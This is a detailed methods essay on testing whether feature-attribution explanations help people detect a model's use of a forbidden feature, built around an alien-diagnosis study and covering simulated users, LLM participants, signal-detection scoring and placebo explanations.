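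In f_wiggle the shortcut is core temperature. Glow has a non-zero weight only in regions 2 and 4, so someone who worked out which temperatures those regions cover could get every answer right under the weight rule without looking at the explanation. Even the crude rule "yes if the temperature is above 0.25" would be right for 75% of aliens if temperatures were evenly spread.

People do look for rules like this. After the practice round, 16 of the 156 participants across Nofshin and colleagues' tasks described rules they had put together from the examples, one of which combined core temperature with glow. The rules were wrong, and the real one is hard to spot in ten practice cases. The simulated users had the temperatures too, and their scores of 0.53 to 0.56 with the weaker explanations suggest they didn't find it either. A longer practice round might have changed that.

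Guo and colleagues prove a general result that shows why this problem is hard to avoid. The explanation software computes its output from the inputs and the model's decision. An ideal reasoner who already has both, and knows how they relate to the correct answers, learns nothing from the explanation. So with a single fixed model, an explanation can only help people with something they could in principle have worked out themselves. How much it helps depends partly on how hard the task's designer has made it to work this out without the explanation.

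The practice cases can also make a test uninformative, even when the test cases are balanced. If the base rate of "yes" is 0.9 and the designer draws ten practice cases at random, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that all ten are "yes". A simulated user trained on those ten cases cannot learn when to say "no", and people might not learn it either. The simulated user will score 50% on a balanced test with every explanation, and the designer may conclude that none of the explanations work.

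### Checks and remedies

A designer can find most of these faults before recruiting anyone, by scoring a few simple strategies against the answer key:

| Strategy to score | Fault it reveals | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| "Always yes" and "always no" on the test cases | The model uses the feature nearly always or nearly never | Balance the answers, or change the model or the forbidden feature |
| The same two on the practice cases | Practice teaches only one answer | Put both answers in the practice round |
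| A cutoff on each input in turn | One input gives the answer away | Use matched pairs or several models |
| Going by the model's decision | The decision gives the answer away | Balance the answers separately for each decision |

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, recommend a similar calculation for experiments with charts, comparing the best possible score without the chart to the best possible score with it before the study begins. They point out that the gap between these scores also affects motivation. In the 0.9 test, a participant who studies every explanation carefully can get at most three more answers right than one who clicks "yes" thirty times, so a bonus for each correct answer would do little to encourage careful reading.

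Balancing the cases is the simplest remedy. Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong for each class in their simulation tests, so that people couldn't succeed by guessing the true label. They also checked that participants understood the balancing. Here, the designer would include as many "yes" as "no" answers among the approvals, and likewise among the refusals. Where the model makes that impossible, as the loan formula does under the output rule, the designer can show only refused women.

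However, a balanced test can make people look better than they would be at the real job. In cancer screening and airport baggage checks, well under 1% of cases contain what the screener is looking for (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*). People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the searches contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Reading the number beside a named feature is easier than these visual searches, so the effect may be smaller for compliance work.

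False alarms also matter more when violations are rare. Suppose a reviewer correctly judges 90% of violations and 90% of clean decisions, and 1% of decisions are violations. Out of 10,000 decisions, the reviewer correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 990, so only one flag in twelve is right. A balanced test is still the best way to compare explanations, but a team that wants to know how its reviewers will perform should also test them at a realistic base rate.

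Matched pairs of cases keep shortcuts from working reliably. For example, a study could show participants the earlier alien with a pulse rate of 0.2 twice, first with a core temperature of 0.3 and then with 0.6. The model returns 1 both times, but it gives glow some weight only the first time. A participant who relies on the diagnosis, or on any trait other than temperature, will give the same answer both times and get one wrong.

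Temperature still reveals the answer, which is unavoidable with f_wiggle alone. The designer could solve this by adding a second model, a copy of f_wiggle with the weights for regions 2 and 3 swapped. Every alien would come from those two regions and be diagnosed twice, once by each model. The correct answer would then be "yes" half the time at every temperature. This would fit the existing cover story, since the screen already attributes the diagnosis to a numbered doctor. Guo and colleagues' result would also no longer apply, because the inputs and the decision would not determine which model produced the decision, so even an ideal reasoner could learn something new from the explanation.

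The same method works for loans under the output rule. The first lender requires a score of 1. It refuses the woman with an income of $50,000 and debts of $30,000 because she scores 0, but it would have approved a man with the same income and debts. The second lender ignores gender and gives her a score of 1, but it requires a score of 2, so it refuses her too. Only the first refusal depends on her gender.

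Including a group that sees no explanations helps reveal shortcuts that the designer didn't think of. If these participants score well above 50% on a balanced test, they are getting answers from something else on the screen. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), a whole-model study with 200 participants, included such a group. Hase and Bansal instead tested the same people before and after they saw explanations. Nofshin and colleagues gave every group some kind of explanation, so their study can compare the kinds but can't measure how well people would have done without explanations.

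This group is worth running first, as a pilot, because it shows how much an explanation could help. Guo and colleagues made this case by reanalyzing two earlier studies. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They did poorly unaided, and explanations raised their accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points. Randomly highlighted words raised it by 7, so much of the gain may not have come from what the explanations contained, and a placebo group is a useful addition. In the other study, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost nothing that people's own judgments had missed, and accuracy changed by 2 points at most, as a pilot would have predicted.

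*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) planned a pilot mainly to confirm that at least one of a neural network's biases was hard to detect. Participants looked at a grid of the network's predictions about two kinds of abstract animal and tried to work out which biases it had learned. If people can spot every bias from the predictions alone, an explanation can't help them find more, even in a test where the correct answers are perfectly balanced.

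## Preparing the explanations and trying them on simulated users

After choosing cases with varied answers, the designer of a test has to choose which explanations to compare. Most studies compare software packages, such as LIME and SHAP. If LIME does better, we can't tell why, because the packages differ in many ways at once. Nofshin and colleagues instead compared explanations that differ in three measurable properties: sparsity, faithfulness and robustness. They built most of these explanations from what they knew about the model. They had also tried generating random attributions and keeping those that scored best on a property, but the results were all about equally faithful and robust.

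### Formulas for the three properties

Let E(x) be the explanation for an input x, which is a list with one attribution per feature. Sparsity is a count:

sparsity = number of non-zero attributions in E(x)

A lower number means a sparser explanation. Faithfulness also has a formula in which lower is better, so its name is infidelity:

infidelity = average, over inputs x′ near x, of L(f(x′), g(x′, E(x)))

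Here g is the output that someone would predict from the explanation alone. For f_wiggle, the function that diagnoses aliens, g works out the diagnosis as the model does, but with the attributions in place of the weights. L is the penalty for a mismatch, for example 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one. (The first version of the paper prints f(x) where this formula has f(x′), but its description fits f(x′).)

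Robustness depends on how fast the explanation changes as the input changes:

instability = maximum, over inputs x′ within distance r of x, of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

The double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. Two aliens might differ only in core temperature, at 0.50 and 0.51. Their true weights differ only for glow, the forbidden trait, which has a weight of 0.2 for one and 0 for the other. If the explanation shows the true weights, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.01 = 20. Robustness makes the task harder for this model, because a robust explanation has to avoid such jumps, while a participant checking for glow needs to see them.

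### Four explanations of f_wiggle

Nofshin and colleagues made four types of explanation for f_wiggle:

- The faithful explanation shows the true weights for the alien's region.
- The sparse explanation keeps the two largest of those weights, ignoring signs, and sets the rest to zero.
- The robust explanation shows one fixed list of numbers for every alien. To find it, they drew many random lists and kept the one with the lowest loss.
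- The sparse and robust explanation is also a fixed list, but with only two non-zero numbers.

According to the appendix, the random numbers came from the range 0 to 1. The real range was probably wider, because a list of positive numbers could never predict a diagnosis of 0, and one robust explanation in the first version, for another function, contains negative numbers.

In the weight matrix, pulse rate, antenna length and hearing score tie for the largest weight in region 1, where glow has a weight of zero. The two largest weights belong to neural sync and skin moisture in regions 2 and 3, and to antenna length and neural sync in region 4. Glow is never among the top two. Leaving out neural sync, which is really a constant, doesn't bring glow into the top two, because pulse rate and eye reflex take its place. The sparse explanation therefore shows a zero beside glow for every alien, and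 anyone who reads it correctly will answer "not used" every time.

The fixed lists fail for a different reason. They show the same number beside glow in every case, so a participant who checks that number will always give the same answer.

| Explanation | Number beside glow in regions 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Answers from reading that number |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0, 0.2, 0, −0.8 | no, yes, no, yes |
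| Sparse | 0, 0, 0, 0 | always no |
| Robust | the same in all four | always the same |
| Sparse and robust | the same in all four | always the same |

If the correct answer is "yes" whenever glow has a non-zero weight, only the first row gets more than about half the cases right. The true weights include nine non-zero numbers in regions 1 and 3 and ten in regions 2 and 4, where the extra one is the weight on glow. In the paper, the faithful explanation averages 9.46 non-zero numbers, so glow had some weight in about 46% of the cases, and always answering "no" would be right in the other 54%.

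The sparse explanation fails because it selects its two numbers by size, and glow's weight ties for fourth largest in both of the regions where it matters. An explanation with six numbers would always include glow, but a shorter option is to show the two largest weights plus the weight on glow, whatever its size. That takes three numbers at most and would let a participant answer every question correctly. Someone designing explanations for a compliance team could do the same whenever the team already knows which feature is forbidden. The experiment is therefore evidence against leaving the forbidden feature out of the display, and much weaker evidence about short explanations in general.

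Nofshin and colleagues also adjusted some explanations so that they differed only in the intended property. To make the sparse explanations of f_wiggle less robust, they multiplied the numbers in randomly chosen cases by four. This doesn't interfere with a forbidden-feature task, because multiplying by four leaves zeros unchanged.

### A good prediction can come with a wrong zero

An explanation can have low infidelity and still be wrong about the forbidden feature. For example, the first alien from the section on building the model scores 0.09 and gets a diagnosis of 1 only because of glow. The sparse explanation keeps only skin moisture, with a weight of −0.9, and neural sync, with a weight of 1. This alien's skin moisture is 0.5 and its neural sync is 1, so someone who uses the explanation to predict the diagnosis gets −0.45 + 1 = 0.55. This is also above zero, so the prediction is correct.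 It stays correct for every alien within a distance of 0.04 from this one, because neither total can fall to zero over so short a distance. With a penalty that counts wrong diagnoses, the infidelity in that neighborhood is exactly zero, even though the explanation leaves out glow, the trait that decided the diagnosis.

A penalty based on the score would catch this error, since 0.55 is far from 0.09. But it would still be an average over all the features' effects, so a small mistake about glow would barely change it, even though the participant's answer depends on whether a single number is zero.

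The paper itself contains the opposite mistake, a nonzero number where there should be a zero. Because f_sparse relies on one input at a time, its true explanation is very sparse, so Nofshin and colleagues had no faithful explanation that wasn't also sparse. To get one, they replaced zeros with made-up numbers. They replaced a lone zero with 0.6, and a pair of zeros with 0.6 and −0.6 so that the two would roughly cancel out.

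For the input (0.6, 0.4, 0.3), the function returns 1 because the first input is above 0.5. A sparse explanation has weights of (1, 0, 0) and a constant of −0.5, which give a score of 0.1. After the change, the padded explanation might have weights of (1, −0.6, 0.6), which give a score of 0.6 − 0.24 + 0.18 − 0.5 = 0.04, so the prediction is still 1. The reported infidelity at this input barely differs, at 0.07 for the padded explanation and 0.04 for the sparse one. But if the second input were forbidden, a participant would see −0.6 beside it and answer "used", although the function did not use it in this case.

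Nofshin and colleagues didn't give people a forbidden-feature task on f_sparse, so the padding couldn't mislead anyone. In forward simulation, where people predict the output, the padding mostly adds clutter. But anyone reusing their "faithful" explanations for a different task should first check whether the zeros are real.

### A decision tree as the participant

Before recruiting people, Nofshin and colleagues ran the study on a simulated user, a decision tree of depth two that applies at most two yes-or-no tests to a case before giving an answer. It trains on ten practice cases with the correct answers, about as many as a person would tolerate in one sitting. It also rounds all numbers to one significant figure, on the grounds that people doing mental arithmetic would too.

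For each alien, the tree receives the measurements, the attributions, the diagnosis and the sum of each measurement times its attribution. The sum includes every feature to simulate a person with time to think, or only the two features with the largest attributions to simulate a person in a hurry.

These are the first version's scores on f_wiggle, averaged over ten runs:

| Task and simulated user | Faithful | Robust | Sparse | Sparse and robust |
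|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden feature, either user | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Forward simulation, with time | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Forward simulation, in a hurry | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The faithful explanation doesn't help the simulated user in a hurry with forward simulation, because that user can't add up all the terms. Time makes no difference in the forbidden-feature task, which requires no addition. This fits the hypothesis that faithfulness matters for the forbidden-feature task almost regardless of how much effort people make.

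Scores with the three weaker explanations are close to the 54% that always answering "no" would get. If the answer key had counted glow as used only when it changed the diagnosis, "no" would have been correct for about 90% of evenly spread aliens, and even a simulated user with a useless explanation should have scored far above 56%. Nofshin and colleagues therefore seem to have counted any non-zero weight as use, regardless of what their printed formula requires.

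A depth-two tree is just big enough to use the faithful explanation perfectly. It needs one cut to separate the positive attributions from zero and another to separate the negative ones. The tree probably falls 6 points short of a perfect score because it has so few practice cases. If ten cases came from the four regions at random, about one set in nine would have no alien from region 2 or none from region 4, and a tree trained on such a set could get a quarter of the test cases wrong. That alone would lower the score by about 3 points on average.

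The same small tree could also have solved the task without any explanation, by cutting core temperature at 0.5, then at 0.25 on one side and 0.75 on the other. It didn't, probably because software usually grows trees by picking the cut that helps most right away. A first cut at 0.5 doesn't help at all, since half the cases on each side are "yes". People don't reason this way, so the tree's failure to find the shortcut is weak evidence that people won't find it.

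The simulation did not add much for a test with a named feature and true weights, because the ranking of the four explanations already follows from the matrix. It was more useful for ruling out bad designs, including the functions that made the task trivial. Nofshin and colleagues say that most of the combinations of task, function and property they first tried showed no preference for any property. Recruiting people to test those combinations would have wasted money. But this also means that the settings they kept are unusual.

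Other choices of simulated user seem to matter less. The explanations mostly ranked in the same order when a small neural network replaced the tree.

They also used the simulated user to pick the 30 test questions for people from 500 candidates:

- ten on which the type of explanation made no difference to the simulated user
- ten that it got right with the best type of explanation
- ten that it got wrong with the best type

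The last group is included in case the simulation underestimates how well people do. Because of it, cases the tree gets wrong make up at least a third of the test, although they were rare among the candidates. The tree's accuracy on these 30 questions should therefore be much lower than 0.94, so people could beat it here without being better at the task overall.

### How closely simulated users have matched people

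In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea of trying out an explanation study on trained models before running it with people. Their method, SimEvals, trains a separate machine-learning model on each type of explanation, using the same information a participant would see, and measures its accuracy on new cases. They tested it on forward simulation, a counterfactual task (does the output rise if this feature rises?) and detecting a fault in the training data.

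The last of these is closest to the whole-model form of a forbidden-feature task. In the faulty data, someone had filled in missing ages with the average, 38, for 10% of the people who earned over $50,000. Half of the models had trained on these data. The user saw many of one model's records and their explanations at once, and judged whether the training data were faulty.

For forward simulation, Chen and colleagues compared their programs with the people in Hase and Bansal's study. For each of the other two tasks, they recruited 80 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 20 per condition. Each person answered 15 practice questions and 15 test questions. The simulated scores below are for 16 practice cases in the first two tasks and 1,000 records per question in the third.

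| Task | Explanation | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% ± 8.8 |
| | Anchors | 89.2% | 75.8% ± 8.5 |
| | None | 82.3% | 70.7% ± 6.9 |
| Counterfactual | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% ± 7.2 |
| | None | 55.6% | 48.6% ± 5.6 |
| Data fault | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
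| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

(A GAM is a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, and the curves serve as the explanation.)

The large gaps between methods seen with simulated users also appear with people. For both groups, LIME stands out in the counterfactual task, and SHAP and GAM stand out in the data-fault task. LIME comes first in one task and near the bottom in another, which is a good reason to try the actual task on simulated users instead of picking the most popular method. The small gaps are not reliable. In the counterfactual task, the simulated users' order for SHAP, GAM and no explanation reverses with 1,000 practice cases.

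The simulated users' score levels don't carry over to people at all. On the data fault, programs scored 100%, while people scored about two-thirds. Chen and colleagues warn against reading the simulated score as a forecast. They think that many of their participants, but not all, worked out how to use LIME in the counterfactual task.

The counterfactual result for SHAP points to a limit of the method. The people's interval lies entirely below 50%, so they may have done worse than guessing. A positive SHAP number doesn't mean that raising the feature raises the output, but it is easy to read it that way. A program that trains on correct answers learns to ignore a number that doesn't help, so its score won't show that the number misleads people. (The evidence is thin, because the people with SHAP didn't differ significantly from those with no explanation.)

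A simulated user is more useful for ruling explanations out than for approving them. If a capable program with plenty of practice can't get the answers from an explanation, people probably can't either. Even if the program succeeds, people may still misread the explanation, lose patience or fall back on a hunch. Rong and colleagues similarly argue in their survey that simulation can't yet replace people, because it leaves out things like cognitive biases.

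For the counterfactual simulation, Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 10,000 cases so that the simulated user couldn't memorize how any single model behaves. This step is worth copying and serves the same purpose as adding a second version of f_wiggle to the test.

### Language models as participants

A language model can take part in a study without training by reading the instructions and screens as text. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) used seven language models to repeat a study in which people rated explanations, predicted an app's output and reported their confidence. The two best models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, matched six of the original study's nine statistical results. They did best on the prediction questions and worst on confidence. *ConSim* (2025) used language models to compare explanations built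 on higher-level concepts, in far larger experiments than would be practical with people. It presents the results as an approximation that can justify a later human study.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It adapted five published studies of explanations, gave them to 14 language models, and measured how closely each model's ranking of the explanations matched people's. The rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse, averaged 0.65 over all models and studies. The best model, GPT-5 mini, averaged 0.88.

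These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because three of the five studies compared only three conditions. Three conditions have six possible orders, and half of those give a correlation of at least 0.5, so a model that ranked them at random would score that high half the time. The number of exact matches is better evidence. In a study of which explanations teach people best, eight of the 14 models reproduced the human order exactly, when chance would give two or three. But success in one study didn't guarantee success in another. Claude 4.8 Opus got the exact order in the teaching study and in one on when people should rely on AI advice, but scored −0.5 in a study where users had to improve a model.

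Kenny and colleagues explain with a simple inequality why a language model might get the order right and the levels wrong. Let the error be the model's average score with an explanation minus the people's. The order of two explanations is safe if

|error for A − error for B| < |people's score with A − people's score with B|

For example, suppose people score 80% with explanation A and 60% with explanation B, while a language model scores 95% and 85%. The model's scores are 15 and 25 points higher than people's. These errors differ by 10 points, which is less than the 20-point gap between people's scores, so the model still ranks A above B. A model that scored 100% with both explanations could not be used to rank them.

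That ceiling is a real danger in a forbidden-feature task. None of the five studies used such a task, but Kenny and colleagues ran into the problem with a text-classification task that the models could do well without help. Checking whether the number beside a named feature is zero should be even easier for a current model. With f_wiggle, a language model would probably tell the faithful explanation from the others. Testing with the model would be less likely to show whether people find the number on a crowded screen, or what they do when the number contradicts their expectations.

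Results from outside explanation research suggest more caution. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found that it didn't simulate their behavior accurately. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found that when small changes in wording greatly changed a question's meaning, the models' answers clearly differed from people's. Even a model trained on data from psychology experiments had this problem. Forbidden-feature questions could cause the same problem, because "did the doctor use glow?" and "did glow change the diagnosis?" are worded similarly but can have different correct answers.

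Nofshin and colleagues also object that a language model comes with hidden assumptions about how much people remember and how well they apply a complicated explanation. With a decision tree, the designer sets those limits and can adjust them after a pilot. They suggest, for instance, simulating two kinds of user, because their participants tended to split into those who worked out how to use the explanation during practice and those who never did.

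## Running the test with people and scoring the answers

The simulated users could tell whether the model had used glow only when they had the faithful explanation, which shows the model's true weights. To see whether the same holds for people, Nofshin and colleagues ran the test on Prolific, a website where researchers pay members of the public to take part in studies.

### Glow, the doctor and the alien researcher

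The participant first reads a notice at the top of the screen that a new law forbids using glow to diagnose aliens. The screen then shows the alien's measurements, each out of 100, and a diagnosis such as "Healthy" from a numbered doctor. Next, a section of "helpful information from the alien researcher" lists the traits that the researcher thinks the doctor used, each with a number. A note explains that numbers closer to 0 mean less influence on the diagnosis. The participant answers yes or no to the question "Did the doctor use glow in the diagnosis?"

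The doctor stands for the model and the researcher for the explanation software. The word "AI" never appears because people's trust in AI varies, which could affect how seriously they take the explanation. Nobody knows what pulse rate is healthy for an alien, so participants have to rely on the explanation and what they learn in practice. In a loan version, by contrast, someone convinced that lenders discriminate against women might answer "yes" whatever the explanation showed. Real compliance employees do have beliefs like that, and a study with aliens can't measure how well they would set those beliefs aside.

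Each participant saw only one type of explanation. They read the instructions, answered comprehension questions, and studied ten practice cases with the correct answers for as long as they liked. After describing their strategy in writing, they judged 30 test cases without seeing the answers.

### Results

In the first version of the paper, each task had 32 participants, or eight per type of explanation. The faithful explanation did best in the glow test, but Nofshin and colleagues called the results preliminary because some of the 95% confidence intervals overlapped. For the revision they recruited 287 people across all the tasks, of whom 156 passed the checks. The median was 10 people per condition, so about 40 people probably took the glow test. The faithful explanation beat each of the other three types with p < 0.01. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the type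 of explanation made no difference.) Making three comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, but the result also passes the stricter threshold of 0.05 / 3, or about 0.017, which corrects for this.

Ten people per group is very few, but the expected effect is huge, because only the faithful explanation shows when the model uses glow.

With the faithful explanation, people also did better than the simulated user, because they put the cutoff at zero. The simulated user, a small decision tree, had to learn its cutoffs from ten practice cases, but someone who understands what zero means doesn't need to have seen every kind of case. But part of the gap comes from the choice of questions, since a third of them were ones the tree had got wrong.

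### What people said they were doing

Nine people wrote that they would check whether the number beside glow was zero, which is the right strategy. Four others compared glow's number with the other numbers. One of these four planned to answer "yes" only if glow's number was among the three largest, ignoring signs. This strategy fails with the faithful explanation, though it is a natural way to read a note about larger and smaller influences. Glow's weight never ranks higher than a tie for fourth, so this person would answer "no" to every case. Another four people compared the alien's glow measurement with its other measurements and ignored the researcher.

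The remaining counts cover all the tasks together. Eleven people made up healthy ranges for the measurements, nine looked for unusually high or low measurements, and 16 found no strategy. "I can't figure out a pattern," one of those 16 wrote. The published counts add up to 104, so at least 52 of the 156 participants are missing from them.

The counts aren't broken down by which explanation each person had, and that matters for judging the nine. Checking for zero always gives the right answer with a faithful explanation, but always gives "no" with a sparse one. If all nine were in the faithful group, nearly everyone in that group worked out the task, but if they were spread evenly over the four groups, only two or three people in the faithful group did.

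Participants who had a robust explanation, with the same numbers for every alien, often noticed that it didn't help. Those who noticed quickly were also more likely to find a strategy that didn't depend on it, so some of the correct answers in that group may have been reached without using the explanation.

In a survey at the end, participants rated the faithful explanations highest for accuracy, as intended. Unexpectedly, they also rated them highly for reducing the number of measurements to look at, although these explanations contain nine or ten non-zero numbers. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that people took the question to be about usefulness in general. Participants may instead have answered it correctly, since anyone who has worked out the task only needs to look at glow.

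### How much the result shows

With the faithful explanation, the participant only has to find the line for glow, check whether its number is zero, and click. So the test partly measures whether people can read one number out of eleven, and the comparison between explanations partly measures whether that number was correct. The written strategies show that reading one number still isn't trivial, and a compliance department would want to know how many of its staff can't do it. But the result doesn't show that people understood how the doctor makes a diagnosis.

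The paper contradicts itself on whether participants had to discover the rule for themselves. Its discussion says that people are "not instructed how to use the explanation to do the task", but a little later says that they "were told explicitly how to use explanations to make decisions". If they had to discover the rule, the test measures problem-solving as well as reading the explanations, and training might remove most of the errors; the errors are more worrying if participants had already been told the rule. It seems more likely that they had to discover it, since people who already had the rule would hardly complain about not finding a pattern.

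The size of the gap between explanations also depends on the choice of test cases. Nofshin and colleagues chose cases by how the simulated user had performed on them, which doesn't fix how many have the correct answer "no". Someone who reads a sparse explanation correctly always answers "no", so they would score 33% if "no" were correct for 10 of the 30 cases and 67% if it were correct for 20. Someone who reads the faithful explanation correctly scores 100% either way. People should score higher with the faithful explanation whatever the mix of answers, but its lead could double or halve even if they read the explanations in the same way.

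Nofshin and colleagues also report results for the top-scoring 50% of participants, among whom the predicted differences are especially clear. This analysis selects people by the outcome it is supposed to measure. Suppose ten people guess on all 30 cases. They will average 15 correct, but the best five will average about 17, or 57%, by luck. Now suppose that half of the group with faithful explanations has worked out the task and scores 100%, while the other half guesses. This group averages 75%, and a group with useless explanations averages 50%. Keeping only the top half of each group widens the gap from 25 points to 43 (100% versus 57%).

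The analysis is meant to show how much an explanation helps people who know how to use it. That is a reasonable question, but sorting participants by their written strategies could give a better answer. Participants described their strategies before the test began, so sorting them this way doesn't select on their scores.

The checks removed 131 of the 287 recruits, or 46%, so the findings apply to people who could pass those checks. The exclusions could also bias the comparison between explanations if one type makes the comprehension questions harder, because the people left in that group would be unusually capable. A study should therefore report how many people it dropped from each group.

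### Scoring yes-or-no answers

The simplest score is the number of correct answers. On 30 cases with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, someone who guesses will average 15. They have a 10% chance of getting at least 19 right and a 4.9% chance of getting at least 20. So a person needs 20 correct answers, or 67%, to beat chance at the usual one-sided threshold of p < 0.05. But if ten people are all guessing, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them reaches 20, so the study as a whole should compare groups.

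A comparison between groups counts each person once, because ten people who answer 30 questions each don't provide 300 independent answers. Someone who has misunderstood the explanation will keep repeating the same mistake. If half of an eight-person group scores 100% and the other half guesses, the 95% interval around the group's average of 75% is about 22 points wide on each side. Such differences within a group could explain why the intervals in the first version overlapped. Nobody in such a group is likely to score near 75%, so plotting each person's score is more informative than giving the average.

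A total also hides which mistakes people make. A hit is a "yes" when the model did use the feature, and a false alarm is a "yes" when it didn't. A missed violation may harm an applicant, while a false alarm wastes an investigator's afternoon, so a compliance team needs both rates. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analyzing human oversight in this way, including how well people detect unfair outputs. The method is called signal detection theory, and it reduces the two rates to two other numbers:

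sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity measures how well the person tells the two kinds of case apart, and it is zero for someone who can't. The criterion measures how much evidence the person needs before saying "yes". It is positive for people reluctant to say it and negative for people who say it readily.

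If someone finds every violation, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. This happens often in short tests. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, recommends adding half a case to each count, so that H = (hits + 0.5) / (number of "yes" cases + 1), and likewise for F. Here are four imaginary participants, scored with that correction on 15 cases of each kind:

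| Participant | Hits | False alarms | Correct out of 30 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes both mistakes equally | 12 | 3 | 24 | 1.55 | 0 |
| Says "yes" readily | 15 | 6 | 24 | 2.10 | −0.81 |
| Says "yes" reluctantly | 9 | 0 | 24 | 2.10 | 0.81 |
| Always says "no" | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 1.86 |

The first three have the same accuracy, but the second catches every violation and the third misses six. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticizes research on AI-assisted decisions for mostly reporting accuracy and how often people agree with the AI, because neither figure shows whether a design has changed how much evidence people demand.

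The last row shows the result of reading the sparse explanation correctly. It is as accurate as random guessing but catches fewer violations, since guessing would catch about half of them.

The hit and false-alarm rates are probably enough for the glow test. The formulas assume that the evidence comes in degrees, but in this test the number beside gender is either zero or not zero. The formulas are more useful when the explanation is noisy, because a small number beside gender could then be an estimation error.

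In that situation, the best criterion depends on the job. If correct answers bring no extra reward, a reviewer should say "yes" when the evidence is more likely under a violation than under a clean decision by at least this factor:

(clean decisions / violations) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Suppose 1% of decisions are violations and a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. The factor is then 99 × 1/50, or about 2. If violations are instead as common as clean decisions, the factor is 1/50, and the reviewer should flag nearly everything. People who practice on balanced cases may therefore use the wrong criterion in a job where violations are rare.

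Asking people how confident they are helps to distinguish guessing from misreading. Either can lead someone to answer "no" wrongly, but a person who is guessing may ask a colleague, while one who has seen a clear zero beside gender will approve the case.

Answer times can reveal people who aren't looking at the explanation. They would also be a good test of the claim that faithfulness matters in this task however little effort people make. For forward simulation, where people predict the diagnosis, Nofshin and colleagues put some participants under time pressure with a countdown and a suggested time per alien (13 seconds in one screenshot). Their published screenshot of the glow test has no timer.

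### Placebo explanations

People may do better with an explanation just because it makes them look more carefully, or because something else on the screen reveals the answer. A placebo explanation looks like a real one but contains no information about the model, so it can help detect both effects.

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, ran such an experiment with 796 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants compared two models that predict Airbnb prices and had to pick the one that would be more accurate on new listings. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The new listings were from New York, so the New York model was always the right choice. Each person made ten comparisons, and for each one saw both models' predictions for a listing, the errors in those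 predictions, and a bar chart of the most important features. The charts came from SHAP, the weights of ridge or lasso linear models, or a random number generator.

| Correct answers | SHAP | Ridge | Lasso | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With 19 features | 52.6% | 55.1% | 54.1% | 49.5% |
| With 27 features | 69.5% | 46.7% | 54.3% | 60.2% |
| Overall | 61.6% | 50.9% | 54.2% | 54.8% |

With 27 features, people in the placebo group, who saw random numbers, chose correctly 60.2% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that they picked the model with the smaller error on the listing in front of them, although they had been warned against it. That shortcut gives the right answer in six of the ten comparisons with 27 features, and in five of the ten with 19. On the larger feature set, people who saw SHAP explanations scored about 9 points above the placebo group and almost 20 points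 above the 50% expected by chance, so comparing them only with chance would overstate how much SHAP helped.

Even 9 points may be an overestimate, because the groups didn't all compare the same models. With 27 features, the SHAP group's two models had accuracy scores of 0.65 and 0.29 on the New York listings, while the ridge group's had 0.61 and 0.46. With 19 features, the ridge models scored 0.448 and 0.440, so neither was much better than the other. SHAP users may have done well partly because their two models were easier to tell apart. In a cleaner experiment, every group would see the same models and predictions, and only the bars would differ.

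This is easy to arrange for the glow test. The placebo group would see the true weights for a different alien, chosen at random. The list would look normal, and the number beside glow would be zero about half the time, but that number would be unrelated to the correct answer. On balanced cases, people who check it would score about 50%, and anyone who reliably did better would have found another source of information. The three weaker explanations in the alien study are already close to placebos, but the sparse one pushes people towards "no", which a good placebo wouldn't do.

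### Comparing explanations with the model's predictions alone

A group without explanations still needs some information about the model. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues gave this group 50 pictures of two abstract animals, Peeky and Stretchy, sorted into five columns by how certain the neural network was of its answer. The two other groups saw the same number of pictures. One group had counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for the network to change its answer. The other had concepts, which are sets of example pictures with highlighted regions, each set standing for a pattern inside the network.

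This is a whole-model task with named features. Participants had to say whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network: the position of the legs, the animal's color, the shape of its blocks, its posture and the background. The first three were relevant. Someone who called everything relevant would get 60%, so that is a better benchmark than 50%.

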